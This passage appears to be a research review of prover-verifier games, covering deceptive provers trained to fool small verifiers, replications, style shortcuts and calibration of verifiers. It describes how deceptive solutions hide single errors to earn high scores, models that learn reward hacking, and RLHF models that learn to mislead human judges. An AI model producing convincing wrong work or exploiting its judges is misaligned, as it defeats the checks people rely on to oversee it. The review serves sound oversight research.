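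Success is also defined by average scores, which can hide wrong solutions that score highly. If the helpful prover's correct solutions average 2 and the attacker's wrong ones average 1.5, the attack fails even if many of the wrong ones score above 2. Someone deciding whether to accept a single solution needs to know how many wrong ones score above a given threshold, which the step counts don't measure. An attacker also has to reach a higher score to succeed if the helpful prover's solutions score higher in later rounds.

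Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the verifier could pick out a correct solution from many. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover, took n of them, half correct and half wrong, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Picking at random would succeed half the time. Without the even split, a prover that is nearly always right would make any verifier look good. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the verifier's worst overestimates, since a single badly overrated solution can get the highest score.

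This measure, balanced best-of-n accuracy, also improved over the rounds. But each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so some of the improvement may have come from the solutions becoming easier to judge. This is also a weaker test of soundness than the attacks, because the wrong solutions were mistakes by a prover that was trying to be right.

### A higher price for an exploit

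"More robust" here means that training a prover to fool the verifier takes more computation, not that no such prover exists. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test a verifier against every deceptive prover in the same model family. All three attackers learned by trial and error from the verifier's scores. None used the verifier's internal weights to search for text that it overrates, a method Anil and colleagues used in their toy tasks. In its summary, OpenAI less cautiously describes a verifier that copes even with solutions written to mislead it.

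A failed attack may also succeed on another attempt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers in reinforcement learning, includes an experiment with ten runs against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, and locked into this behavior within about 170 steps. One unsuccessful run would therefore be weak evidence that the judge is robust. The synthesis also mentions a reward model that withstood attacks based on its gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score, but a model in training still learned to exploit it.

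The number of steps also depends on the attacker's starting point. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance levelled off rather than collapsing. An attacker who already has a working exploit doesn't need any training steps, so a verifier that takes many steps to break in the laboratory could be easy to break once someone has published a method.

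### What still fooled the verifier

Early exploits were crude. In a round 0 example, John takes three exams in 3 hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The deceptive prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts 3 hours to 150 minutes, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, but the verifier still gives the solution a high score.

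Later exploits were generally subtler. OpenAI gives two deceptive solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. In round 1, the prover works out Shawna's age correctly but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, does every later calculation correctly, and gets 75. A verifier can catch the first error by checking the multiplication, but it has to compare the solution with the question to catch the second.

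To see whether this was a general pattern, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each piece of the deceptive solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst piece stayed very low. The solutions were becoming sound except in one place, which GPT-4 could still find.

Even after three rounds of learning from deceptive solutions, though, the small verifier could still miss errors that most people would notice at once. In one problem from round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 to February 28 and gets 75 logs from each tree, so he needs 600 logs, or 8 trees. The deceptive solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, which it rounds up to 17 trees. The verifier also gave this solution a high score.

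### Rewarding convincingness alone

The version with a single prover and no assigned roles gives some idea of how much the roles matter. Kirchner and colleagues call this version "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. They then collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout its training and added them to the next verifier's data.

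The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, although the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute got worse again at one stage. Balanced best-of-n accuracy also rose. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with deceptive provers trained on the other two rewards, robustness rose in some rounds but not in others. Verifiers from the version with roles became harder to beat with all three rewards, including the two that their own training had not used. This is the best evidence in the experiment that assigning roles helps, but the comparison isn't clean because the two versions had different stopping rules and separately tuned data mixes.

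Rewarding convincingness is risky if the judge never learns from its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models in the usual way, with a reward based on human preferences and no instruction to deceive, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24.1% on reading comprehension and by 18.3% on programming.

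### Can people check the solutions?

A small verifier partly stands in for a person. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be legible, meaning people could easily check them and notice errors. They tested this with 75 paid raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper.

One sample task is to find the total weight of a container of animals. Its solution is short, at around 200 words. It includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad" (meaning the two weigh the same), then reaches the correct total of 260 pounds.

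The raters gave 15,983 judgements. None worked for more than four hours or found out whether their answers were right. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four raters who did no better than chance. The solutions came from the initial model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover trained only to get correct answers. For each prover, the raters saw at most one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem. About a third of the problems in each round were unusable for this because a prover always got them right or always got them wrong.

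Training only for correct answers made solutions much harder to check. They became longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimised ones.

Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's. It also solved far more problems than the initial model, though fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers.

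Legibility rose over the rounds, but only back to its starting level, so the training improved accuracy without making solutions easier for people to check than the initial model's. The transfer from a small model to people is still striking, because no human judgements went into the training.

The way the study counts errors is also a problem. The study instructed raters to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the automatic grader checks only the final answer. A rater who rejected an incoherent solution with the right final answer was following the instructions, but would presumably have been counted as wrong. This probably exaggerates the errors on the prover trained only for correct answers, because its reasoning was the least coherent.

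The finding that people also get worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors comes from an earlier pilot with 10 raters, who had a minute for each solution. The main study didn't include the deceptive prover. In the pilot, raters' accuracy on deceptive solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order, over about a month, so they may have been more tired or bored by the later ones. Practice could instead have improved their accuracy and hidden a larger decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" for this reason, but their abstract reports the decline alongside the main result without that warning.

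The human results for convincingness-only training come from the same pilot, which found no significant change over three rounds. It is therefore still unknown whether assigned roles make solutions more legible to people.

If the decline is real, the training that makes a verifier more robust also produces a model that writes errors people miss.

### Replications and later tests

Kim and Lee (2026) ran the closest replication, using 16,000 arithmetic problems and open models, with Llama-2-7B as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Training was too slow at first, so they gave the deceptive prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores within each batch. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, different prompts, and a loss on each solution instead of a ranking loss.

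Two of the original patterns appeared again. The helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training, and the deceptive prover eventually stopped finding exploits. In round 4, the deceptive prover went through the training problems eight times without matching the helpful prover's scores, and Kim and Lee stopped there. A more robust verifier could explain this failure, but so could interference between the two roles, which shared their weights. The helpful prover was also weak, solving only 22.3% of the test problems, so it is hard to say how a stronger pair would have done.

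In Kim and Lee's own version of the game, where the model rewrites an existing solution, the deceptive role needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1. Over eight rounds, the helpful role's solutions became shorter and better structured. They count this as an improvement in legibility, but had no human raters to test it.

One of the paper's examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The helpful solution from round 8 works out that today's number is 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The deceptive solution from the same round has the same two steps but answers 126. To know which is right, a reader has to do the addition. This is only one example, but it shows how a solution can become harder to check as it gets shorter and tidier.

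Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment is similar to the original but larger. They trained their provers and verifier for eight rounds and, like Kirchner and colleagues, restarted the models each round and trained them on all the data collected so far. They used expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts, instead of reinforcement learning. The best protocols let the verifier question one or two provers over several turns, and they improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

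When the verifier was trained alone or as the judge of a debate, it accepted few programs to begin with. Training it only on the attempts in which it guessed correctly had the side effect of making it accept even fewer. A verifier can thus become harder to fool just by rejecting more programs.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether newer models still trade legibility for accuracy. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions, gave the first part of each to two much weaker models, and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four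 most accurate and ranked first for helpfulness, so high accuracy and useful reasoning can evidently go together. The study had no deceptive prover, so its results are evidence about the legibility of honest reasoning, not the robustness of a verifier.

Newer verifiers can also resist a fair amount of deception without any special training. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions in front of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Sonnet knew the correct answers, and Haiku didn't know that Sonnet was trying to mislead it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1%. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%, though the difference of six answers could be due to chance.

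These rates are low, but Sonnet was following instructions and had not been trained specifically against Haiku. Kirchner and colleagues' attackers had thousands of steps to find out what their verifier would accept. The test also included no correct answers, so it didn't measure completeness.

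## Can the verifier cheat by recognising which prover is speaking?

The verifier can cheat if the two provers write in noticeably different ways. The helpful prover's solutions are nearly all correct and the deceptive prover's are nearly all wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by recognising the author without checking the work. This stops working once a deceptive prover copies the helpful prover's style. The risk depends on prover separability, which is how easily the verifier can identify the author from surface features such as length, layout and wording.

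Suppose each prover writes 500 solutions, and 95% of the helpful prover's solutions are correct while 95% of the deceptive prover's are wrong. One verifier judges by style, accepting everything that looks like the helpful prover's work and rejecting the rest. Another checks the work itself and judges 90% of each prover's solutions correctly.

| Invented numbers | Helpful prover | Deceptive prover, own style | Deceptive prover, copied style |
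|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong solutions | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| Right judgements, going by style | 475 | 475 | 25 |
| Right judgements, checking the work | 450 | 450 | 450 |

In training, the verifier that judges by style gets about 950 of 1,000 solutions right and the one that checks the solutions gets about 900, so training favours judging by style. After the deceptive prover copies the helpful prover's style, the verifier that judges by style accepts every wrong solution and gets only about 500 right, while the one that checks still gets about 900.

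The shortcut also does harm when there is no attacker. If someone uses only the helpful prover after training, every solution will be in the helpful style, so a verifier that judges by style will accept all 500, including the 25 that are wrong.

Suppose a verifier sees equal numbers of solutions from each prover, accepting those in the helpful prover's style and rejecting those in the deceptive prover's. If a share a of the helpful prover's solutions is correct and a share b of the deceptive prover's is wrong, the verifier is right (a + b)/2 of the time. *RRM* (2024) describes a similar problem in reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by scoring longer answers higher.

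The ranking loss in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment doesn't stop the verifier from cheating by recognising the prover. If only the correct solution in a pair comes from the helpful prover, the verifier can add 3 points for that prover's style and get a loss of about 0.05 without checking either solution. A verifier that gives both solutions the same score has a loss of 0.69.

In theory, training stops the verifier from relying on style, because the deceptive prover scores higher by copying the style that the verifier accepts, and style then stops predicting correctness. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the provers learn.

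### Telling the provers apart

In the verifier's training data, most correct solutions came from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the deceptive role, so Kirchner and colleagues tested how well a very small model, a discriminator, could identify which role wrote a solution. They trained a separate discriminator for every 400 steps of the prover's training, each on a small set with equal numbers of solutions from each role.

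They measured how well the discriminator told the provers apart by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random deceptive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the reward from the main training run, which puts convincingness first, the area was close to 1 at the end of the first round and near 0.5 throughout the last. With the other reward, which puts the role first, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

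A discriminator this small presumably can't check the work, so its success in the first round probably came from surface features. Its failure in the last round is harder to interpret, because a larger verifier might still pick up differences in style that the discriminator missed. The deceptive role also took longer to start giving wrong answers in later rounds, so for part of the last round both roles may have been writing mostly correct solutions.

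### Why the reward may matter

The two rewards score clumsy wrong solutions differently. In the made-up paint example, the convincingness-first reward gives the deceptive role less for the unconvincing $60 solution than for the correct $75 one. The role-first reward gives it more for the $60 solution (−0.5) than for the $75 one (−2).

Under the role-first reward, the deceptive role can make quick gains by being wrong in any way. In training, its accuracy fell quickly, while the verifier's scores for it rose more slowly than under the convincingness-first reward. That reward pushes both roles towards whatever the verifier scores highly, which probably keeps their styles more similar.

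Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions stop making the verifier more robust once the provers have separated completely. A round with the role-first reward ended only when the deceptive role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones, so by then the current verifier gave high scores to both styles. The next verifier could learn to reject the new deceptive style without learning to check whether solutions are correct. The deceptive role could then find another style, and later verifiers would learn to reject that one too.

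There is little evidence for this hypothesis. The role-first reward produced provers that were easier to tell apart and verifiers that were less robust, but the rewards also differ in other ways. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the data mix for the convincingness-first reward but not for the role-first reward, and they didn't test the role-first solutions on people. A cleaner experiment would keep the reward fixed and vary only the style, for instance by having another model rewrite every solution in the same style before the verifier is given it.

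Early separation between the provers doesn't necessarily ruin training. The provers also separated quickly in the first round of the main training run, and its later verifiers still became more robust.

Kim and Lee removed the advantage of clumsy wrong solutions in another way. They give a reward of −2 to any solution that doesn't fit the role or that fits but scores no higher than average. In the deceptive role, the $60 solution and the $75 solution would both get −2. They report no discriminator test, so it isn't clear whether this kept the two roles' styles similar.

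### The same shortcut in other judges

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) tests this kind of shortcut in models that rate image quality. During training, the prompt included a cue that was either correlated with people's ratings of the image or independent of them. Models trained with the informative cue agreed better with people as long as the cue stayed informative, and the rank correlation rose by 0.026 to 0.069. When the test reversed the cues, each of these models did worse than its control. For two cues that stated the quality outright, the correlation fell from about 0.88 to roughly zero.

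Even an arbitrary label, A or B, had an effect, though a weaker one. This label most resembles an author's style because it has no bearing on quality in itself. When the label was removed, the model did about as well as its control, so it had also learned to judge the images. A verifier of written solutions might likewise learn to check them to some extent but still rely on style when it can.

A verifier can also take shortcuts that don't depend on who wrote the solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the problem statement barely changed reward models' scores for solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. A verifier with this weakness would struggle to catch the deceptive solution that misreads the problem as making Shawna five times as old as Aliya, because everything after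 the misreading is consistent. *EST-PRM* (2026) found that models that score each step of a solution are sensitive to structural changes, such as redundant steps, that don't affect the final answer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied what happens when different models write the good and bad examples. They trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The training loss fell close to zero within a few steps, but the models remained easy to misuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave fully harmful answers to 56% of test requests, compared with 16% when it had written both answers in each pair and a reward model had picked the better one.

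These were chat models learning to refuse, not verifiers, and the answers differed in content as well as style. But the study suggests that removing obvious differences isn't enough. In another version, where the preferred answers came from an existing dataset, the harmful rate was 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that the irrelevant features a reward model picks up can be numerous and unknown, so nobody can list them all for removal. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, found that the signal left after removing identifiable clues was spread out rather than concentrated in a few features. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

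Wang and colleagues found the lowest rates of harmful output when the preferred and rejected answers were moderately separable. When the answers were very hard to tell apart, the models may have had too little to learn from. Verifier training should likewise make the provers hard to tell apart while keeping the difference between correct and wrong solutions clear.

### Breaking the link between author and correctness

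If half of each prover's solutions are correct, a verifier that judges only by which prover wrote a solution will be right just 50% of the time. The balance has to hold for each prover separately, because a balanced total could still consist of correct solutions from the helpful prover and wrong ones from the deceptive prover. Balancing the deceptive prover's solutions may be difficult late in a round, when it writes few correct ones.

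Kirchner and colleagues also tested a version without roles, so the verifier had no separate helpful and deceptive provers to tell apart, but its gains in robustness were less consistent. The prover's answers went from mostly correct to mostly wrong during training, so the verifier could still have used style to infer how far training had gone, and therefore how likely an answer was to be wrong.

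Kim and Lee's game weakens the link between role and correctness without any selection, because the helpful role must also defend the original model's mistakes, and that model was right on only 57% of test problems. If the deceptive role is always wrong, a verifier that judged by style alone would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 95% in the invented example, so it has more to gain from checking the answers. But the reward penalises the helpful role for making a wrong answer more convincing than average, so that role gets little training in defending mistakes.

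Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same problem when training a critic on an expert's reasoning and a model's attempts. Labelling all the expert's reasoning good and all the model's attempts bad would encourage the critic to learn style. They instead labelled the model's attempts good when the answer matched the expert's, and added copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted to the bad examples, so the good and bad examples each included text from both the expert and the model. Using the critic to choose among several attempts raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, but that result for the whole method doesn't show how much the mixing contributed.

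Inserting errors into a correct solution can also produce pairs that differ in a single error. Someone could copy the $75 solution, change 2.875 to 3.25, and carry the mistake through to $100. Both solutions then have the same style, so any points for style cancel out in the ranking loss and the verifier has to find the error to tell them apart. If the mistake weren't carried through, the changed number would clash with the next line, and the verifier could look for inconsistencies, as Xu and colleagues' reward models seem to do. A trained generator can also supply errors, as in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), though it may leave its own stylistic traces.

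Another option is to change the style and keep the content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the preferred answer in each training pair to neutralise features such as formatting and verbosity, then measured how much the reward model's preference changed. The more it changed, the less weight the pair got in training, down to a minimum of a tenth. On the hard part of a benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is the score expected from guessing.

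Liu and colleagues got the best results by updating the weights throughout training. When they set the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with no weights. Prover styles change from round to round, so a fixed list of features to watch for would probably go out of date too.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) instead trains a reward model for images and text alongside an extra branch that represents text-only shortcuts, then removes the branch after training. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose by 6.4 and 6.8 points for two model sizes. A small discriminator that identifies which prover wrote an argument could perhaps play the same role in training a verifier.

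### Testing with a new prover

These remedies may fail without training accuracy showing it, so the verifier also needs a test in which recognising its old provers doesn't help. Anil and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers are one such test. If the verifier relies mainly on style, a new prover can fool it by giving a wrong answer in a style it accepts, and should need little training to do so.

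Newly trained provers took longer to fool Kirchner and colleagues' later verifiers, which would be surprising if the verifiers had learned only to recognise the provers they were trained with. The verifiers also became more accurate at picking a correct solution from many candidates. All the candidates came from provers in the helpful role, so a verifier that only recognised the role would have done no better than chance.

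Recognising the author can also fail as a source of reward. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a model to imitate expert answers, with a critic that classified each answer as the expert's or the model's. As the imitation improved, the critic's judgements became random guesses, which made training unstable. They changed the critic's task to comparing an expert's answer with the model's, and allowed ties. A verifier that judges correctness still has a signal when the two provers' styles match perfectly, because one solution is right and the other is wrong.

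A more direct test would follow *Of Chains and Gains* and reverse the cue. Another model could rewrite the deceptive prover's solutions in the helpful prover's style, and vice versa, without changing the reasoning or the answers. A verifier that checks the work should give about the same scores as before.

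## How does the ratio of helpful to deceptive evidence affect calibration?

A verifier that ignores style and checks the work can still be badly calibrated if the proportion of correct solutions is different in use than it was in training. Even a good verifier is unsure about some solutions, and its confidence in those should depend on how common wrong solutions are.

Suppose for now that the helpful prover is always right and the deceptive prover always wrong. Let π be the share of solutions that come from the helpful prover, and let m be whatever the verifier notices about a solution. By Bayes' rule,

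log [P(correct | m) / P(wrong | m)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + log [P(m | helpful) / P(m | deceptive)]

The left side is the log-odds that the solution is correct. The last two terms are the log-odds of the training mix and the evidence in the solution itself. A verifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities, learns their sum, because its loss is lowest when its score equals the share of correct solutions among those that look the same to it. Every score therefore includes the log-odds of the training mix.

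For example, say that a verifier can tell only whether a solution is convincing, and that 90% of the helpful prover's solutions are convincing, compared with 30% of the deceptive prover's. The right confidence is then:

| Helpful : deceptive | Convincing solution | Unconvincing solution |
|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 98% | 73% |
| 50:50 | 75% | 13% |
| 5:95 | 14% | 1% |

Three verifiers trained on these mixes would rank solutions identically, and each would be perfectly calibrated on its own mix. But on a 50:50 mix, the 95:5 verifier would have an expected calibration error of 0.38. If each verifier accepted every solution to which it gave more than a 50% chance of being correct, the 95:5 verifier would accept everything and the 5:95 verifier would accept nothing.

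Provers sometimes fail at their roles, so the share of correct solutions can differ from the share of helpful ones. If a share π of solutions comes from the helpful prover, which is right with probability a, and the rest come from the deceptive prover, which is wrong with probability b, the share of correct solutions is πa + (1 − π)(1 − b). Kim and Lee's helpful role defends the answers of a model that was right on 57% of test problems. If each role supplied half the solutions and the deceptive role were always wrong, only about 28% of the verifier's training solutions would be correct.

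### Correcting for a different mix

When only the mix changes, the verifier doesn't need retraining. Its odds need multiplying by the new mix's odds and dividing by the old mix's:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If a verifier trained on equal numbers of helpful and deceptive solutions gives a convincing solution a 75% probability of being helpful, the odds are 3 to 1. If 95% of the solutions in use are helpful, the odds before seeing the solution are 19 to 1 rather than even. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 57 to 1, or about 98%.

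We can estimate an unknown mix, π, from the share of solutions that look convincing. In the example, that share is 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π), so if 84% of solutions look convincing, π must be 0.9.

Both calculations assume that the 90% and the 30% stay fixed, but a deceptive prover that is still learning will change the 30%. Suppose it learns to make 60% of its solutions convincing while the mix stays at 50:50. The right confidence in a convincing solution falls from 75% to 60%. But 75% of all solutions now look convincing, and if the calculation still assumes 30%, the estimate of π rises to 0.75 and the "corrected" confidence rises to 90%, even though the share of helpful solutions is still 50%.

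Two studies of the same pair of models suggest that the problem is real. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer graduate-level science questions and break its case for each answer into three to five claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 then challenged the weakest claim until it accepted or rejected the answer, or ran out of turns. Neither model had special training for this. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without Sonnet changing them, and 84.2% of those were correct. Accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower among the remaining answers. Haiku therefore accepted roughly 84% of Sonnet's correct answers and a little over half of its wrong ones.

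In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same questions, Haiku accepted only 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that Sonnet defended on purpose, so it was far more likely to accept an honest mistake than a deliberate one. This is probably because honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for both models, whereas the deceptive Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including the easy ones. A correction that assumes a single acceptance rate for wrong answers would fail here even if the ratio of helpful to deceptive evidence were known.

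These figures also give a rough idea of how much the mix matters. When all the answers are honest, an accepted answer is 84% likely to be correct. That likelihood would fall to between 75% and 78% if half the answers came from the deceptive Sonnet, and to between 26% and 34% if 95% did.

### Soundness makes the ratio matter less

Let c be the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and s the share of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted solution is correct are π / (1 − π) × c / s. As s approaches zero, these odds grow without limit whatever the mix. With c at 90%, the probability that an accepted solution is correct is:

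| Wrong solutions accepted | 95:5 | 50:50 | 5:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 75% | 14% |
| 3% | 99.8% | 97% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 94% |

The gap between the extreme mixes shrinks from 85 points to 6. By contrast, a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds no evidence, so the mix alone determines how far to trust an accepted answer. Sedoc and colleagues found something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. With weaker pairs of models, accepted answers could be no more accurate than the rest, or even less accurate.

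Better soundness, however, makes only acceptances more reliable. The odds that a rejected solution is correct are π / (1 − π) × (1 − c) / (1 − s), which hardly change as s falls from 3% to 0.3%. At 95:5, even the verifier in the bottom row would be wrong in 66% of its rejections, and reducing that figure requires better completeness.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure. Take the patches that Merlin, the helpful prover, picks from images of one class. On average, the chance that an image containing such a patch belongs to the other class is at most

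ε_c + t / (1 + t), where t = κ × [ε_s / (1 − ε_c)] × [P(other class) / P(this class)]

Here ε_c and ε_s are the completeness and soundness errors. The factor κ allows for data in which patches are concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. The ratio is between classes, not provers, because both provers see every image. With κ = 1, balanced classes, ε_c = 0.1 and ε_s = 0.3, the second term is 25%, which matches the 75% in the example. Since ε_s multiplies the ratio, halving the soundness error offsets a doubling of the imbalance. This version of the bound assumes that Morgana, the deceptive prover, finds every patch that could fool the verifier. If Morgana is weaker, the bound needs another factor.

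### Why a ranking loss gives scores, not probabilities

Because Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, the mix drops out of its loss. Let f₁(z) be how common a solution z is among correct solutions to a problem, and f₀(z) how common it is among wrong ones. In a pair of solutions z and z′, the odds that z is the correct one are

[f₁(z) × f₀(z′)] / [f₀(z) × f₁(z′)]

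The loss is lowest when V(z) − V(z′) is the logarithm of these odds. That is the case whenever

V(z) = log [f₁(z) / f₀(z)] + k,

where k can be any number and can differ from problem to problem. The score therefore contains the evidence term from Bayes' rule without the mix term, plus an unknown constant.

Because of that constant, a score of 2 on one problem can be weaker evidence than a score of 1 on another. The score also can't reflect how often the prover solves a given problem. If the prover solves one problem 99% of the time and another 5% of the time, the training pairs for both are still half correct and half wrong. When two solutions are both wrong, one still gets the higher score.

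The penalty on V² determines the constant by pulling the average score on each problem towards zero, but an average of zero doesn't correspond to even odds. In the running example, the evidence adds +1.10 to the log-odds for a convincing solution and −1.95 for an unconvincing one. These average −0.12 over a balanced set, so a weak penalty would raise every score by about 0.12, and reading a convincing solution's score as log-odds would give 77% instead of 75%. This error is small, but on other problems it could be larger or in the opposite direction.

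Platt scaling can turn such a verifier's score V into a probability by fitting the curve p = σ(aV + b) to labelled solutions. This makes the probabilities depend on the ratio of helpful to deceptive solutions in the labelled set, because b absorbs the log-odds of that mix. If the mix changes, b is easy to refit.

### The ratios that researchers chose

Kirchner and colleagues balance their data by label rather than by prover, so half the solutions from each round are correct. A verifier trained on this data with cross-entropy would be underconfident if it were used to check the helpful prover alone, since that prover is right more than half the time. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, and correcting for this would raise a confidence of 75% to 82%.

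Kim and Lee give the two roles equal weight but weight round i in proportion to 2^i. After rounds 0 to 4, the newest round makes up 52% of the mix and round 0 only 3%. Kirchner and colleagues give the earlier rounds equal shares. Favouring the latest round prepares the verifier for the attacks it is most likely to face next, but may leave it overconfident about old ones.

Suppose a trick appears in 30% of the wrong solutions in round 0 and never again, and 10% of correct solutions in every round look the same to the verifier. With five equally weighted rounds and balanced labels, the verifier's confidence that such a solution is correct would be 63%. If each round had twice the weight of the one before, it would be 91%. If a deceptive prover then went back to using the trick as often as in round 0, the right confidence would be 25%.

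Wäldchen and colleagues set the ratio in the loss instead of the data, with a weight of γ on Morgana's patches and 1 − γ on Merlin's. To see the effect on confidence, take a patch that Merlin sends only for boats, with frequency p₁, and Morgana sends only for islands, with frequency p₂. If q is the probability that Arthur, the verifier, gives to "boat", his loss on this patch is

−(1 − γ) p₁ log q − γ p₂ log (1 − q)

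The loss is lowest when Arthur's confidence q satisfies q / (1 − q) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × [p₁ / p₂]. Changing the loss weight γ therefore affects the log-odds exactly as changing the mix of data would. If p₁ is three times p₂, as in the running example, Arthur's confidence is 75% at γ = 0.5, 60% at γ = 0.67 and 50% at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0, his confidence is 100%, however often Morgana sends the patch.

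Their experiment with census records compared γ = 0 with γ = 0.67. At 0.67, Merlin hid the entry for sex only when the penalty for showing it was much higher, and accuracy then fell to 45%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because an answer of "Don't know!" to Merlin counts as a failure. When the data still included marital status and relationship, accuracy under the higher penalty was 71%, mostly because Merlin used the relationship entry.

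The experiment is good evidence that Morgana needs some weight, but two values of γ can't show how much is best. Wäldchen and colleagues reported the training checkpoint with the highest completeness among those with at least 90% soundness, and they didn't measure calibration.

Their experiments on handwritten digits come closer. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin's patches contained little information about the digit, so Arthur would have been far too confident if anyone else had shown him the same patches. With γ at 0.75 and a soundness error below 5%, this effect disappeared, and Arthur made more errors when the patches were small.

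### Mixing clean and adversarial examples

A similar problem arises in adversarial training of image classifiers, where a classifier learns from images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes, often mixed with unaltered (clean) ones. The parallel is imperfect because an altered picture of a dog keeps the label "dog", so the share of altered images doesn't change how common each label is. Any effect on calibration comes from what the classifier learns.

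*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) compares training on only altered images with training on an even mix of clean and altered images. The even mix usually gives higher accuracy on clean images but less robustness. The paper also proves that neither approach works for some problems. In its example, a perfect classifier exists for clean inputs, but an attacker can make the two classes look alike. If 30% of the inputs belong to the rarer class, both approaches lead to an error of 30%. The paper's own method also uses an even mix, but it can reach zero error because it trains the classifier to be less confident about altered inputs rather than to keep predicting the original label. The way a verifier learns to treat deceptive evidence may therefore matter more than the proportion of that evidence.

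Other studies measure calibration but keep the mix fixed. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), adversarial training raised the expected calibration error on clean images from 2.9% to 3.7–4.0%. It cut the error from 16.6% to 9.9–10.8% on images with corruptions not made by an attacker, such as blur or noise. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that standard adversarial training improved calibration on clean images, but that the calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly during training. The two papers' results on clean images differ, possibly because the 2021 study used unusually small alterations. The finding about attacked images is more worrying for verifiers, because a verifier could be well calibrated on ordinary solutions while its calibration on deceptive ones is poor and getting worse.

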